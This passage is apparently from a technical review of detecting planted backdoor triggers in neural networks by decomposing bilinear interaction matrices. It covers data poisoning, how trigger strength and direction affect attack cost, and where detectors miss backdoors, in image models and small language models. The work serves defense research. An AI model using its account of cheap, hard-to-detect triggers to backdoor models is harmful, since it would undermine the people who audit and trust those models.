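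All this assumes that training finds the best u. Seddik and Seddik also trained u together with the other parameters, with S = 1.5, π = 0.1 and equal noise in all directions, so whitening changed nothing. The overlap between the learned u and the trigger was 0.95 of its maximum at A = 4, but only 0.64 at A = 16. The rest of u pointed along the difference between the classes. In this model, the eigenvector for a very strong trigger is therefore a mixture of the trigger and an ordinary class feature.

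### Why curvature makes attacks cheaper

A linear neuron, with β fixed at zero, can also learn a backdoor. The poisoned cloud tilts w towards −v (in whitened coordinates) by an amount proportional to πA. The trigger moves an input by A, so it pushes the neuron's output down by an amount proportional to πA². With curvature, β is proportional to πA² while the effects are small. The neuron multiplies β by the square of the input's displacement, A², so the push from curvature is proportional to πA⁴.

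For a constant push, the trigger strength an attacker needs scales as π^(−1/2) for the linear neuron and as π^(−1/4) for the quadratic one. An attacker who poisons a hundredth as much data therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong in the linear case but only about 3.2 times as strong in the quadratic case. Both attacks approach the same maximum success rate, about 98.5% for S = 1.5. If networks behave like this neuron, training may favor storing backdoors in quadratic terms, where an eigendecomposition could find them.

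To test the scaling laws, Seddik and Seddik estimated μ and Σ from pairs of image classes, then drew 10,000 training points from Gaussian distributions with those parameters. The pairs were the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and ships and birds from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The fitted slopes were close to −1/4 and −1/2. This confirms the algebra for finite samples but is weaker evidence about real images, because the training points were synthetic.

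At π = 0.01 and α = 1, the reported success rates were 97% with curvature and 15% without it on MNIST, 95% and 7% on Fashion-MNIST, and 53% and 33% on CIFAR-10. The backdoor's curvature probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because clean accuracy on MNIST also differed, at 97% with curvature and 85% without it, whereas the theory predicts nearly equal values.

In a separate experiment closer to practice, Seddik and Seddik trained a neural network once with internal features that adapted to the data and once with those features frozen. The network with adapting features needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction.

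### Quiet directions are the cheap ones

The required strength α is proportional to 1/T, so a trigger with a larger T needs less strength. Seddik and Seddik's formula implies that T is large when the trigger lies along directions in which the data vary little, although they write that T is large along directions in which the data already vary. If v is an eigenvector of Σ with variance s², then T² = vᵀΣ⁻¹v = 1/s². A variance of 9 gives T = 1/3 and a variance of 1/4 gives T = 2, so the attacker needs one-sixth as much strength in the lower-variance direction.

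*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) supports the formula over the prose. It proves that for a linear classifier with squared loss, and a trigger unrelated to the class difference, the most effective trigger is the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. In its experiments with ResNet-18, a standard image network, triggers along low-variance directions were also more effective.

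Seddik and Seddik's image tests used the direction of greatest variance, which by their formula is the least favorable choice for the attacker. Because that direction is an eigenvector of Σ, the whitened trigger is parallel to the original trigger, so these tests could not show the distortion described above.

The correction helps defenders. When v is an eigenvector of Σ, the condition uᵀΣu = 1 gives u = v/s, and the eigenvalue of Q is β/(2s²). For the same β, a trigger in a low-variance direction therefore leaves a larger eigenvalue than one in a high-variance direction.

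Flynn and colleagues also varied the strength of the trigger during training while keeping it fixed at test time. As the training trigger got stronger, the attack success rate rose and then fell. Very strong triggers make the poisoned examples so easy to classify that a small weight along v is enough, and with such a small weight, the weaker trigger at test time has little effect on the output. In Seddik and Seddik's model, the trigger is equally strong in training and testing, so the success rate levels off instead of falling. But in both models, the weight that detects the trigger shrinks at high strengths.

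### What this implies for detection

Seddik and Seddik do not propose a detector, so what follows is inference from their model. A clean neuron has Q = 0 and a poisoned one has Q = (β/2)uuᵀ, so in this setting any nonzero eigenvalue would be a sign of poisoning. In a real layer, if one class varies more than the other along some direction, squared terms help separate the classes even without poison, so a clean layer will also have nonzero eigenvalues. At most, we can expect a backdoor to add a rank-one term to an interaction matrix that already contains many others.

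A backdoor may also be in the linear term wᵀx, where it creates no such eigenvector. The classifiers that Flynn and colleagues analyse have no quadratic term, yet the attacks on them still succeed. Adding a constant input, as in the previous section, makes the linear term part of the interaction matrix, where it produces two eigenvectors with eigenvalues ±‖w‖/2. The input part of each is all of w, which is the sum of the trigger and the ordinary class signal.

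The trigger can be a small part of that sum. With S = 1.5, π = 0.01 and A = 10, Seddik and Seddik's formulas for the linear neuron give an attack success rate of about 40%. Yet after whitening, w's component along the trigger is only 12% as large as its component along the class difference.

The trigger is easier to see when the weights contain less other signal. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) prove that the weights of a linear regression align with the trigger, but they assume that the clean labels are unrelated to the inputs, so no class signal mixes with the trigger.

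### A small eigenvalue can have a large effect

It is natural to inspect the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues first. But an eigenvector contributes λᵢ(vᵢᵀx)² to the output, which depends on the input as well as on the eigenvalue. Take Q = diag(3, 1, 0.5), whose eigenvectors are the three coordinate axes, and let the trigger set the last coordinate to 5:

| Eigenvalue | Contribution for clean input (1, 1, 0) | Contribution for triggered input (1, 1, 5) |
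|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Total | 4 | 16.5 |

The term with the smallest eigenvalue contributes about three quarters of the output for the triggered input. An analyst who kept only the terms with the two largest eigenvalues would get 4 for both inputs and miss the backdoor. Ranking eigenvectors by their average contribution on clean data would be worse, because the trigger's direction would score zero.

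Experiments on deep networks have found triggers below the top of the ranking, although in a different matrix, the input Hessian. This matrix contains the second derivatives of the model's loss with respect to its input. The matrix of second derivatives of xᵀQx is 2Q, but a deep network's input Hessian depends on the data, so computing it requires running the model.

Granziol and Flynn put a small cross in the corner of MNIST digits and trained a one-layer classifier on them. The cross was clearly visible in the Hessian's top eigenvector. As they reduced the fraction of poisoned training data for a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network, the trigger disappeared from the top eigenvector well before the attack stopped working.

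Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, looked beyond the top eigenvector. In one set of CIFAR-10 models, trained with a penalty on large input gradients, the eigenvector that best matched the trigger was the third at a poison fraction of 0.8% (overlap 0.67), the second at 1% (0.94) and the first at 2% (0.95). A defender who checked only the top eigenvector would have missed the trigger at 0.8% and 1%, even though the second eigenvector matched it closely at 1%.

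Granziol explains the delay with a model that predicts from an input's similarity to each training example. A tight cluster of poisoned examples creates a bump in the model's output. A triggered input near the top of the bump gets almost the full effect, but the eigenvalue Granziol tracks is the squared slope, which is close to zero there. For a bump of width ℓ and an input at a small distance r from its centre, this eigenvalue is r²/ℓ⁴ times the squared effect. Moving the input ten times closer to the centre cuts the eigenvalue a hundredfold but hardly changes the effect.

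The derivation leaves out another term of the Hessian, which is proportional to the model's error and may not be zero. Near the top of the bump, however, this term is almost the same in every direction, so it would not pick out the trigger's direction either.

### When does a rank-one term stand out from noise?

Even when a trigger has its own rank-one term, the rest of the matrix can obscure it. If the rest is noise, we can use random matrix theory to calculate exactly when this happens. The eigenvalues of a large symmetric matrix of independent random entries follow the semicircle law, which *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses as a baseline for noise. They fill an interval with sharp edges, and almost none fall outside it. We can scale the noise matrix X so that the edges are at −2 and 2, and add a trigger term θvvᵀ with strength θ > 0.

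Suppose that X + θvvᵀ has an eigenvector y whose eigenvalue z lies above the noise. Then (zI − X)y = θ(vᵀy)v. Multiplying by the inverse of zI − X, then by vᵀ, and cancelling vᵀy gives

vᵀ(zI − X)⁻¹v = 1/θ.

If v has no special relation to X, the left side is close to G, the average of 1/(z − t) over all the noise eigenvalues t. For the semicircle law, G satisfies G + 1/G = z. G equals 1 at the edge, z = 2, and falls towards zero as z increases. The equation G = 1/θ therefore has a solution only if θ is greater than 1, and the solution is z = θ + 1/θ.

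This is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold, named after three mathematicians who found such a transition in a related kind of matrix. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, prove a general version that also covers the eigenvectors. For semicircle noise, the squared overlap between the top eigenvector and v is 1 − 1/θ² above the threshold and zero below it, in the limit of large matrices:

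| Strength θ | Top eigenvalue | Squared overlap with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 (no outlier) | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 |

At a strength of 0.8, the trigger is still in the matrix and affects the output, but the top eigenvector contains no information about it. At 1.5, there is an outlier eigenvalue, but nearly half of its eigenvector's squared length is noise. A negative term, like the one in Seddik and Seddik's neuron, behaves the same way at the lower edge of the spectrum.

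If the matrix entries have standard deviation s and the layer has n inputs, the noise edge is at 2s√n and the threshold for a trigger to stand out is at s√n. For n = 512 and s = 0.01, these are about 0.45 and 0.23. With four times as many inputs and the same s, the trigger would need to be twice as strong. Because a sticker covers only a few pixels, a defender might search for sparse directions, but finding them in noise can be computationally hard.

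### Trained weights are not random noise

The calculation assumes that the noise is independent of the trigger term, that at least one of the two has no preferred direction, and that the number of added terms stays fixed as the matrix grows. The noise spectrum doesn't have to be a semicircle, since Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi allow other shapes, each with its own threshold. The three assumptions above are harder to defend for a trained network, where the same training run produces both the ordinary weights and the backdoor.

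*SETOL* (2025), a theory of learning based on the spectra of weight matrices, describes independent entries in these matrices as typical of a network before training. According to *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), the eigenvalues of WᵀW for a layer's weights W start close to the random-matrix prediction and become heavy-tailed during training, meaning that very large values are much more common than predicted. The trained spectrum therefore has no sharp edge beyond which an eigenvalue is automatically suspicious.

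Afanasiev, Berlyand and Kiyashko (2025), in *Asymptotic behavior of eigenvalues of large rank perturbations of large random matrices*, represent trained weights as the sum of a random matrix and a highly correlated one, which can have full rank and a growing number of outliers. A trigger in such a matrix would be one outlier among many, most of them useful features that the network learned from clean data.

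Most of this work concerns ordinary weight matrices, but the entries of an interaction matrix are sums of products of weights, so they are not fully independent even before training. A defender would have to work out or simulate the noise spectrum for the particular layer.

Finally, an outlier eigenvalue may not correspond to any learned feature, let alone a trigger. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) shows that a few abnormally large weights can push eigenvalues beyond the noise edge by themselves. These outliers remain after shuffling the entries of the weight matrix, which destroys the correlations between entries but keeps their sizes. In the paper's networks, which had no backdoor, they appeared when test accuracy collapsed late in training.

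## What has eigendecomposition found in bilinear networks?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of interaction-matrix eigenvectors on a standard backdoor benchmark. The evidence comes from small bilinear networks, most of them without backdoors, which researchers searched for hidden rules, overfitting and simple circuits. One group planted a backdoor in a bilinear network, but compared saved versions of the network and did not look for the trigger among its eigenvectors.

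### The eigenvectors of a clean digit classifier

Pearce and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with an embedding, one bilinear layer and a final matrix that gives each digit a score. They decomposed the interaction matrix for each digit. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for the digit 5 differed noticeably from zero. The first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors are less intuitive, but they generally match features that rule out a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right.

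Models trained from different random starting points had similar top eigenvectors. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.8 and 0.9. A defender could therefore try to find a backdoor by training a clean model of the same design and looking for an eigenvector that only the suspect model has.

Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. But this accuracy was measured on clean inputs, so discarding an eigenvector that responds only to a trigger would not reduce it.

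Individual predictions can also depend on more than the top few eigenvectors. For one badly drawn 5, the positive eigenvectors supported 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The model chose correctly because the negative eigenvectors suppressed 5 much less than the other digits. Dooms and colleagues describe a similar case in their three-layer classifier for house numbers, where a 3 looked almost like a 9. The largest positive contribution favoured 9, but many smaller negative contributions outweighed it.

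### A hidden labelling rule

The closest thing to a test of hidden behaviour comes from a 2023 public challenge. Contestants received a classifier trained on MNIST images with a secret labelling rule and had to work out the rule from the model. The rule labels an image "true" if it resembles one particular picture of a 1, or the negative of that picture, and "false" otherwise. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found the rule by combining several methods, with the help of the dataset and a hint.

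The eigenvector method does not work on the original network, which is not bilinear, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same rule. Using only the weights, they decomposed the difference between its "true" and "false" outputs. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and the rest were close to zero. The top eigenvector, displayed as an image, revealed the target picture.

One eigenvector is enough because a single square fits this rule almost perfectly. Let t be the target picture, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and let **1** be the image whose pixels are all 1, so the negative is **1** − t. If the entries of v sum to zero, then vᵀ(**1** − t) = −vᵀt, and squaring removes the minus sign. For example, with four pixels, t could be (1, 1, 0, 0) and v could be (1, 1, −1, −1)/2. The dot product is then 1 for the target and −1 for its negative, (0, 0, 1, 1), so both give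 a square of 1, while an all-white image gives 0.

The network also had to learn how much similarity is enough for a "true" output. Without biases, it fitted quadratic patterns that generalised poorly, so Pearce and colleagues included biases for this task. The learned bias acted as a threshold by lowering the "true" output. Two smaller eigenvectors overfitted the training images but disappeared with stronger regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting).

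Weight analysis succeeded here, but the case was easy. The secret rule was the only thing the network learned, whereas a backdoor shares its interaction matrix with the network's main task. There was also only one sensible output direction to examine. The test was not blind, because Pearce and colleagues trained the network themselves and the solution to the challenge was already public.

### Stray pixels and masks

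Overfitting in MNIST classifiers looks more like a trigger. The digits sit in the middle of the picture, so pixels near the edge are almost always blank. When Pearce and colleagues trained a classifier without regularisation, images of its top eigenvectors showed the overfitting as large entries at some of these edge pixels. Like a sticker in the corner, these pixels hardly affect clean accuracy because they are rarely active, but they can change the output when they are.

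Adding random noise to the training images removed the artefacts and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. Shifting, rotating or blurring the images did not prevent the artefacts, and neither did dropout, which switches off random units during training. A defender who downloads a finished model can't choose how it was trained, so its eigenvectors may contain these artefacts even if nobody has tampered with it.

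The effect of noise on the number of eigenvectors a defender must inspect is less clear. Pearce and colleagues write in their main text that more noise leads to a spectrum of lower rank, which would mean fewer eigenvectors to inspect. But in the measurements in their appendix, noise increased the number of important eigenvectors, while weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced it.

To check that the eigenvectors affect the model's behaviour, Pearce and colleagues turned them into masks, fixed patterns added to every image. They built the masks without running the model, aiming to make it classify other digits as 3s.

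The eigenvector itself makes a poor mask because eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so a pattern along one also activates others. The pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse, avoids this. For each eigenvector in a set, it gives a mask whose dot product is 1 with that eigenvector and 0 with the others. For v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the mask for v₁ is (1, −0.75), since its dot product with v₂ is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. The mask can look quite different from its eigenvector, and in the experiment only the eigenvector resembled a 3.

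The masks lowered accuracy significantly more than randomly shuffled versions did, and the model misclassified more digits as the intended one. The masks worked even on a model trained with noise. For a model trained without noise, Pearce and colleagues restricted the mask to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images, and it still had more effect than a shuffled one.

These results are good evidence that the leading eigenvectors influence the output. They also show that finding a trigger-like pattern doesn't prove someone planted a backdoor. The edge mask came from a clean model, but like a trigger, it is a fixed pattern near the border of the image that pushes the model towards a chosen answer.

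The same decomposition works for convolutional layers, which process an image by applying small filters at every position. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) adapts it to agents trained by reinforcement learning. The analyst chooses a combination of output channels and obtains "eigenfilters", each the size of one filter patch. With 3 × 3 patches and 64 input channels, the interaction matrix is 576 × 576, regardless of image size. The method could suit a sticker that may appear anywhere in the image, because the layer applies the same eigenfilter at every position. A sticker larger than the patch would not fit in one eigenfilter.

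### A word that reverses sentiment

A trigger in a language model changes how the model responds to the rest of the text. The word "not" has a similar effect. Pearce and colleagues found part of the mechanism behind this effect in a six-layer bilinear language model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Their output direction was a sparse autoencoder feature that is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely.

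In the interaction matrix for this direction, negation features interact strongly with features that would otherwise make negative words more likely. Neither kind has much effect by itself, so the circuit works like an AND gate. If the current word is "not" and the model would otherwise predict "bad", the prediction shifts towards "good".

Two eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. They are nearly equal and opposite, like those of x₁x₂. The contributions of a sentiment feature cancel in the same way unless a negation is present. Both eigenvalues are well outside the range expected from noise. Interactions between different features have a typical standard deviation of 0.004, and a random 512 × 512 matrix of entries with that standard deviation would have eigenvalues between about −0.18 and 0.18.

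An approximation using only these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activity, and 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked this circuit. It also helped that "not" is common in English and that the autoencoder had learned features for it, advantages a defender might lack.

To see whether other features are as simple, they repeated the approximation for many features in this model and in two larger models trained on web text, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. The correlation averaged about 0.65 with one eigenvector, and with two it was above 0.75 for most features. That is high for two directions out of hundreds, but a correlation of 0.75 still leaves 44% of the variance unexplained.

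These correlations cover only inputs on which the feature is active, and they depend heavily on the autoencoder. In the 335-million-parameter model, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59. Its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15, so an analyst could not have told from that error how much the longer training mattered. The comparison also left out features that were active fewer than ten times in 100,000 samples, which would probably include a feature for a rare trigger.

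### Deleting an eigenvector

If a trigger did have its own eigenvector, a defender might want to remove it without damaging the rest of the model. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, argue that bilinear layers are well suited to this. They analyse an idealised form of training that moves the interaction matrix Q directly towards a target matrix Q*. They assume that Q and Q* are sums of terms along the same perpendicular directions, with cᵢ and sᵢ as the sizes of the i-th term in each. Then

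dcᵢ/dt = −(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)(cᵢ − sᵢ),

where aᵢ and bᵢ measure how strongly the two factors of Q already point along the i-th direction. The equation for cᵢ contains no other term's size or target. Setting one sᵢ to zero and training further would therefore remove that term and leave the others alone.

In practice, training compares outputs on data, not the matrices themselves, and correlations in the data can link the terms. The argument also requires the trigger to be perpendicular to the ordinary features. If they overlap, deleting an eigenvector removes part of both. Nema and colleagues ran experiments on arithmetic, physical dynamics and unlearning ordinary tasks, but not on backdoors.

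### A planted backdoor in a bilinear network

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted a backdoor in a one-layer bilinear classifier for SVHN, a dataset of digits cropped from photos of house numbers. After ordinary training, they trained the model further with a small black diamond added to the upper-right corner of 10% of the training images and those images relabelled as 9. The attack success rate reached 96%, and clean accuracy was 85% on training images and 81% on test images. The same set-up reached 83–85% on validation images in another of their experiments, so accuracy gave little sign of the backdoor.

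They then compared checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, using a measure called tensor similarity. It compares the functions the checkpoints compute, not their stored weights or their outputs on clean images. It is calculated from the weights alone but covers a whole distribution of random inputs.

Take one output of a bilinear layer without biases, and let A and B be its symmetric interaction matrices at two checkpoints. If the entries of x are independent standard Gaussian numbers, the average product of the two outputs is

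⟨A, B⟩ = E[(xᵀAx)(xᵀBx)] = 2 tr(AB) + tr(A) tr(B),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Tensor similarity scales this in the same way as cosine similarity:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / √(⟨A, A⟩⟨B, B⟩).

For a model with several outputs, one sums the inner products ⟨·, ·⟩ over all outputs before dividing. The result is 1 if and only if the two models compute the same function up to a positive factor. The calculation is exact, so it needs no random inputs. It depends on the eigenvectors, since tr(AB) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(vᵢᵀwⱼ)², where λᵢ and vᵢ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of A, and μⱼ and wⱼ are those of B.

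Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues summarise the comparisons in a separation score, Δ. It is the average similarity between checkpoints that are both from before or both from after the backdoor was inserted, minus the average similarity between one from before and one from after. If these averages were 0.9 and 0.5, Δ would be 0.4. A higher score means the clean and backdoored versions are more clearly separated.

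| What is compared | Separation score Δ | What it requires besides the checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 | Clean images |
| Stored weights, by cosine similarity | 0.15 | Nothing |
| Tensor similarity, all outputs | 0.24 | Nothing |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 | The target class |
| Outputs on triggered images | 0.62 | The trigger |

Tensor similarity separated the versions better than the other two methods that require no knowledge of the attack. Comparing only the output for 9 separated them more clearly. A defender would not know that 9 was the target, but could calculate the score for each of the ten digits. The output for 4 also changed, perhaps because a 4 looks like a 9, so the scores may not identify a single class.

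None of this recovers the trigger. Tensor similarity compares two models with a single number, which doesn't show that the trigger is a diamond or where it is. The defender also needs a checkpoint from before the poisoning, which someone who has downloaded only the final model won't have.

A natural next step would be to subtract the two interaction matrices for the digit 9 and inspect the eigenvectors of the difference, since unchanged features would cancel. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use differences between models to track how they learn and forget the digit 9, but do not report these eigenvectors for the backdoor. They acknowledge that their experiments demonstrate detecting changes more thoroughly than attributing them to particular components.

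A low similarity between checkpoints doesn't show that a change was malicious either, because a legitimate change in the training data can also cause it. In their forgetting experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues added digits to the training set one at a time and later removed the 9s. The function for 9 changed sharply when 9s entered or left the training set, but stayed similar when training continued on the same digits. A defender also can't use one score for one backdoor to decide where to set the threshold or how many false alarms to expect.

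The drop in similarity is a poor guide to the harm a trigger can do. Suppose the clean matrix is diag(1, −1, 0), the backdoored one is diag(1, −1, 0.2), and the trigger sets the third coordinate to 5. The trigger adds 0.2 × 25 = 5 to the output, but the tensor similarity of the two matrices is still 0.985. This is because tensor similarity averages over standard Gaussian inputs, which rarely have a coordinate as large as 5.

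Real inputs are rarely Gaussian, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also compared tensor similarity with the similarity of actual outputs on nine toy input distributions. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of them but only 0.61 for the ninth, where one of the four inputs was always −10 and many weights therefore had no effect on the answer. A backdoor would create a similar mismatch because its weights matter little on clean inputs, but so would harmless unused weights.

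Tensor similarity also worked on a two-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters, built entirely from bilinear attention. It separated phases of training that other measures blurred together, but did not show what the model had learned in each phase. Researchers working on bilinear language models still struggle to reverse-engineer a single language task, and can't yet explain a model the size of GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters). Discarding unimportant directions leaves fewer to study in each layer, but the rest are densely connected to the next layer. Requiring the directions to be perpendicular makes these connections harder to simplify.

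### The nearest results in ordinary networks

Standard backdoor benchmarks use ordinary networks, so the exact method does not apply to them. For TrojAI, Reese and colleagues describe simpler weight features, such as averages, norms and matrix rank, as well as the eigenvalues of the Hessian.

Two papers from autumn 2026 look for unknown backdoors in weights by other means. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to read the raw weights of toy transformers and answer questions about anomalies in them. Its training examples included models with harmless defects but no backdoored ones. It detected backdoors with an AUC of 0.93 on a standard attack and 0.81 on a mixture of four attacks, without a reference model. The toy transformers had only about 2,000 parameters each.

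*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) comes closer to reading out the trigger. Khilar takes the weight difference ΔW between a fine-tuned language model and a trusted reference model, then measures how strongly it acts on each token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary. This measure is the length of ΔWx, where x represents the token at a given layer. Its square is a quadratic form whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of ΔW. Khilar evaluates the form for every token rather than finding its eigenvectors, and compares the results with those for clean fine-tuned models. For all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small language models, the top-ranked candidate was part of the trigger phrase. In a smaller test, the method recovered all three triggers with the comparison to clean models and none without it.

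Ranking tokens avoids one weakness of eigenvectors, which can mix several features and may not correspond to any input a user could type. But Khilar's method requires the base model and several clean fine-tuned versions of it, and it runs the base model to obtain x. Khilar also tried a bilinear version, which examined how fine-tuning changed the matrix that attention uses to compare pairs of tokens. It did not work, but Khilar later found a bug in it and so considers the idea untested.

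## Can ordinary networks be examined in this way?

The eigenvector method is exact only when each output of a layer is a quadratic function of the layer's input. In most deployed models, the ReLU or gated layers and the attention layers do not meet this condition. A defender can change the model so that the condition holds, or instead use the quadratic form WᵀW, which exists for any weight matrix but carries less information.

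### Why the exact method stops

No matrix Q can reproduce a ReLU unit, because a quadratic form has the same value for x and −x. If wᵀx = 3, the unit outputs 3 for x and 0 for −x. Adding a constant input doesn't help, because no quadratic polynomial is zero everywhere on one side of a boundary and non-zero on the other.

The gated layers in models such as Llama and Mistral come closer to being bilinear. They compute (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx), where σ is the Swish function, σ(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)). When z is large and positive, σ(z) is almost equal to z and the unit behaves like a bilinear one, but when z is large and negative, σ(z) is almost zero. For example, if wᵀx = 2 and vᵀx = 4, the gated unit outputs 7.9 and a bilinear unit would output 8. If vᵀx is −4 instead, the outputs are −0.14 and −8.

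A defender can build an interaction matrix from a gated layer's W and V, but the matrix will be badly wrong wherever a gate is closed, and the defender can't find out which gates a trigger closes without having the trigger. Pearce and colleagues add in their workshop paper that activation functions like the gate's usually create interactions of every order, while a matrix can represent only pairwise interactions.

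Normalisation is less of a problem. The common kind divides x by a multiple of its length and then applies fixed weights. One can absorb these weights into Q. The division then only multiplies xᵀQx by a positive number, so the eigenvectors stay the same.

Attention is a mixed case. To decide how much token i should draw on token j, an attention head computes a score

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀMxⱼ, with M = W_QᵀW_K,

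where W_Q and W_K are the head's "query" and "key" matrices. This is a bilinear form, but it takes two different vectors, so symmetrising M would lose information. For example, if M has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), then xᵀMx is zero for every x, yet the score for xᵢ = (1, 0) and xⱼ = (0, 1) is 1. One can still get eigenvectors by joining the two vectors into one long vector (xᵢ, xⱼ). The matrix of the joint quadratic form has eigenvalues ±σₖ/2, where the σₖ are the singular values of M, and each of its eigenvectors joins a left singular vector of M to plus or minus the matching right one. For the scores, singular-value analysis and eigendecomposition are therefore the same thing.

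The softmax then replaces each score by its exponential and divides by the sum of the exponentials over all the tokens in view. If two tokens have scores 2 and 0, the first gets 88% of the attention. If a third token with a score of 4 is added, the first token's share falls to 12%, although its own score has not changed. The matrix M gives the scores exactly, but it doesn't determine how the head will divide its attention, because that depends on the rest of the text.

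The head then passes each attended token through two more matrices, "value" and "output", whose product is an ordinary linear map. In a one-layer language model with a bilinear layer, Pearce and colleagues sent an earlier word through a head's value and output matrices, let it interact with the current word in the bilinear layer, and listed which pairs made a quotation mark likely. For one head, 99 of the top 100 weights were for a verb of speech, such as "say" or "whisper", followed by a comma or a colon. A two-word trigger could show up in a similar list. However, the list shows a pair's effect only if the head attends to the earlier word, which depends on the softmax.

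### Training a model that fits the method

A laboratory that wants to be able to inspect its own model can build it from polynomial parts. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained four language models of about 500 million parameters on web text, with either gated or bilinear layers and either softmax or bilinear attention. In bilinear attention, the weight that token i gives to token j is the product of two scores,

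(xᵢᵀM₁xⱼ)(xᵢᵀM₂xⱼ),

with no exponential and no division by a sum.

Riggs measured how much training each model needed to reach the same loss. Replacing the gated layers made almost no difference. Replacing the attention slightly increased the training needed, and the fully polynomial model needed about 4% more data. It also had about 10% more parameters, and Riggs assumed equal speed per step although the softmax models had better-optimised code. Allowing for both, Riggs estimates that the polynomial model is between 15% worse and 10% better. In earlier runs at the size of GPT-2 small, the polynomial models did much worse. Riggs suspects that the training code was tuned to softmax models of that size, which is plausible but untested.

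Bilinear attention could require less computation than softmax attention for long texts. Its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of the square of the length, so with heads of width 128 it should need less beyond roughly 128² = 16,384 tokens. (The post gives 1,600, apparently by mistake.) However, it can express fewer attention patterns than softmax attention.

Some polynomial models have a degree higher than two, so the eigenvectors of a single matrix can't describe them. A bilinear attention head, for example, multiplies two scores by the attended token's value, so its output has degree two in xᵢ and degree three in xⱼ. Analyzing it requires the tensor methods for deep stacks, such as the similarity measure of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, and these too work only on models with the modified architecture.

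### Converting a finished model

Someone who has downloaded a finished model can't choose its architecture, but may be able to change it afterwards. Pearce and colleagues did this in 2024 with TinyLlama-1.1B, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters and gated layers. They used a version of Swish with an adjustable parameter β:

σ_β(z) = z/(1 + e^(−βz)).

At β = 1 this is the model's original function. At β = 0 the denominator is always 2, so σ₀(z) = z/2 and the layer is bilinear. They set β to zero at once in one run and lowered it gradually in another, while training the model further on about 105 million tokens of web text. Both runs ended at the same loss, which was close to what they would expect if the model had been bilinear from the start, and more training lowered it further. The conversion took one graphics card and 0.0035% as many tokens as the model's original training.

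This deals with the gated layers but leaves the softmax in place. The defender also examines a different model from the one they downloaded. The extra text almost certainly doesn't contain the trigger, so nothing in it makes the model keep the backdoor. If the converted model's eigenvectors pointed to a trigger, the defender could try it on the original. If they didn't, the original might be clean, or the conversion might have damaged the backdoor. Pearce and colleagues did not convert a backdoored model, so we don't know how often conversion damages a backdoor.

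Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, propose a compromise: keep a nonlinear gate, but choose one that disturbs the eigenvectors as little as possible. In the form they use for their experiments, the gate is

σ(z) = (z − c·sgn(z)) / (1 + λ|z|), with c = 0.01 and λ = 0.5,

where sgn(z) is the sign of z. For small z this is close to z, as in a bilinear layer. For larger z it flattens out, reaching 1.33 at z = 4 and 1.67 at z = 10, and it never exceeds 2. Negative values mirror positive ones, so the gate never closes on one side as Swish does.

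They trained small image classifiers with this gate and decomposed W and V as if the layer were bilinear. The leading eigenvectors looked like the digits or garments they belonged to, and the most important ones had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a truly bilinear model. On Fashion-MNIST, the model with the new gate reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for the bilinear model and 86.8% for the Swish model. On MNIST, all three reached about 97.8%. In a four-layer model trained on children's stories, the new gate had the lowest loss, but by less than 0.01.

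The model only approximates the bilinear layer these eigenvectors belong to, so the formula Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢᵀx)² does not give its exact output, and the error grows with the size of the gate's input. If a strong trigger drives that input to 10, the formula exaggerates the effect sixfold. A defender might tolerate this, since an exaggerated direction is still visible. But the model has to be trained with this gate from the start, and Abohwo and Mosen did not test the gate on a backdoor.

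### What a weight difference can reveal

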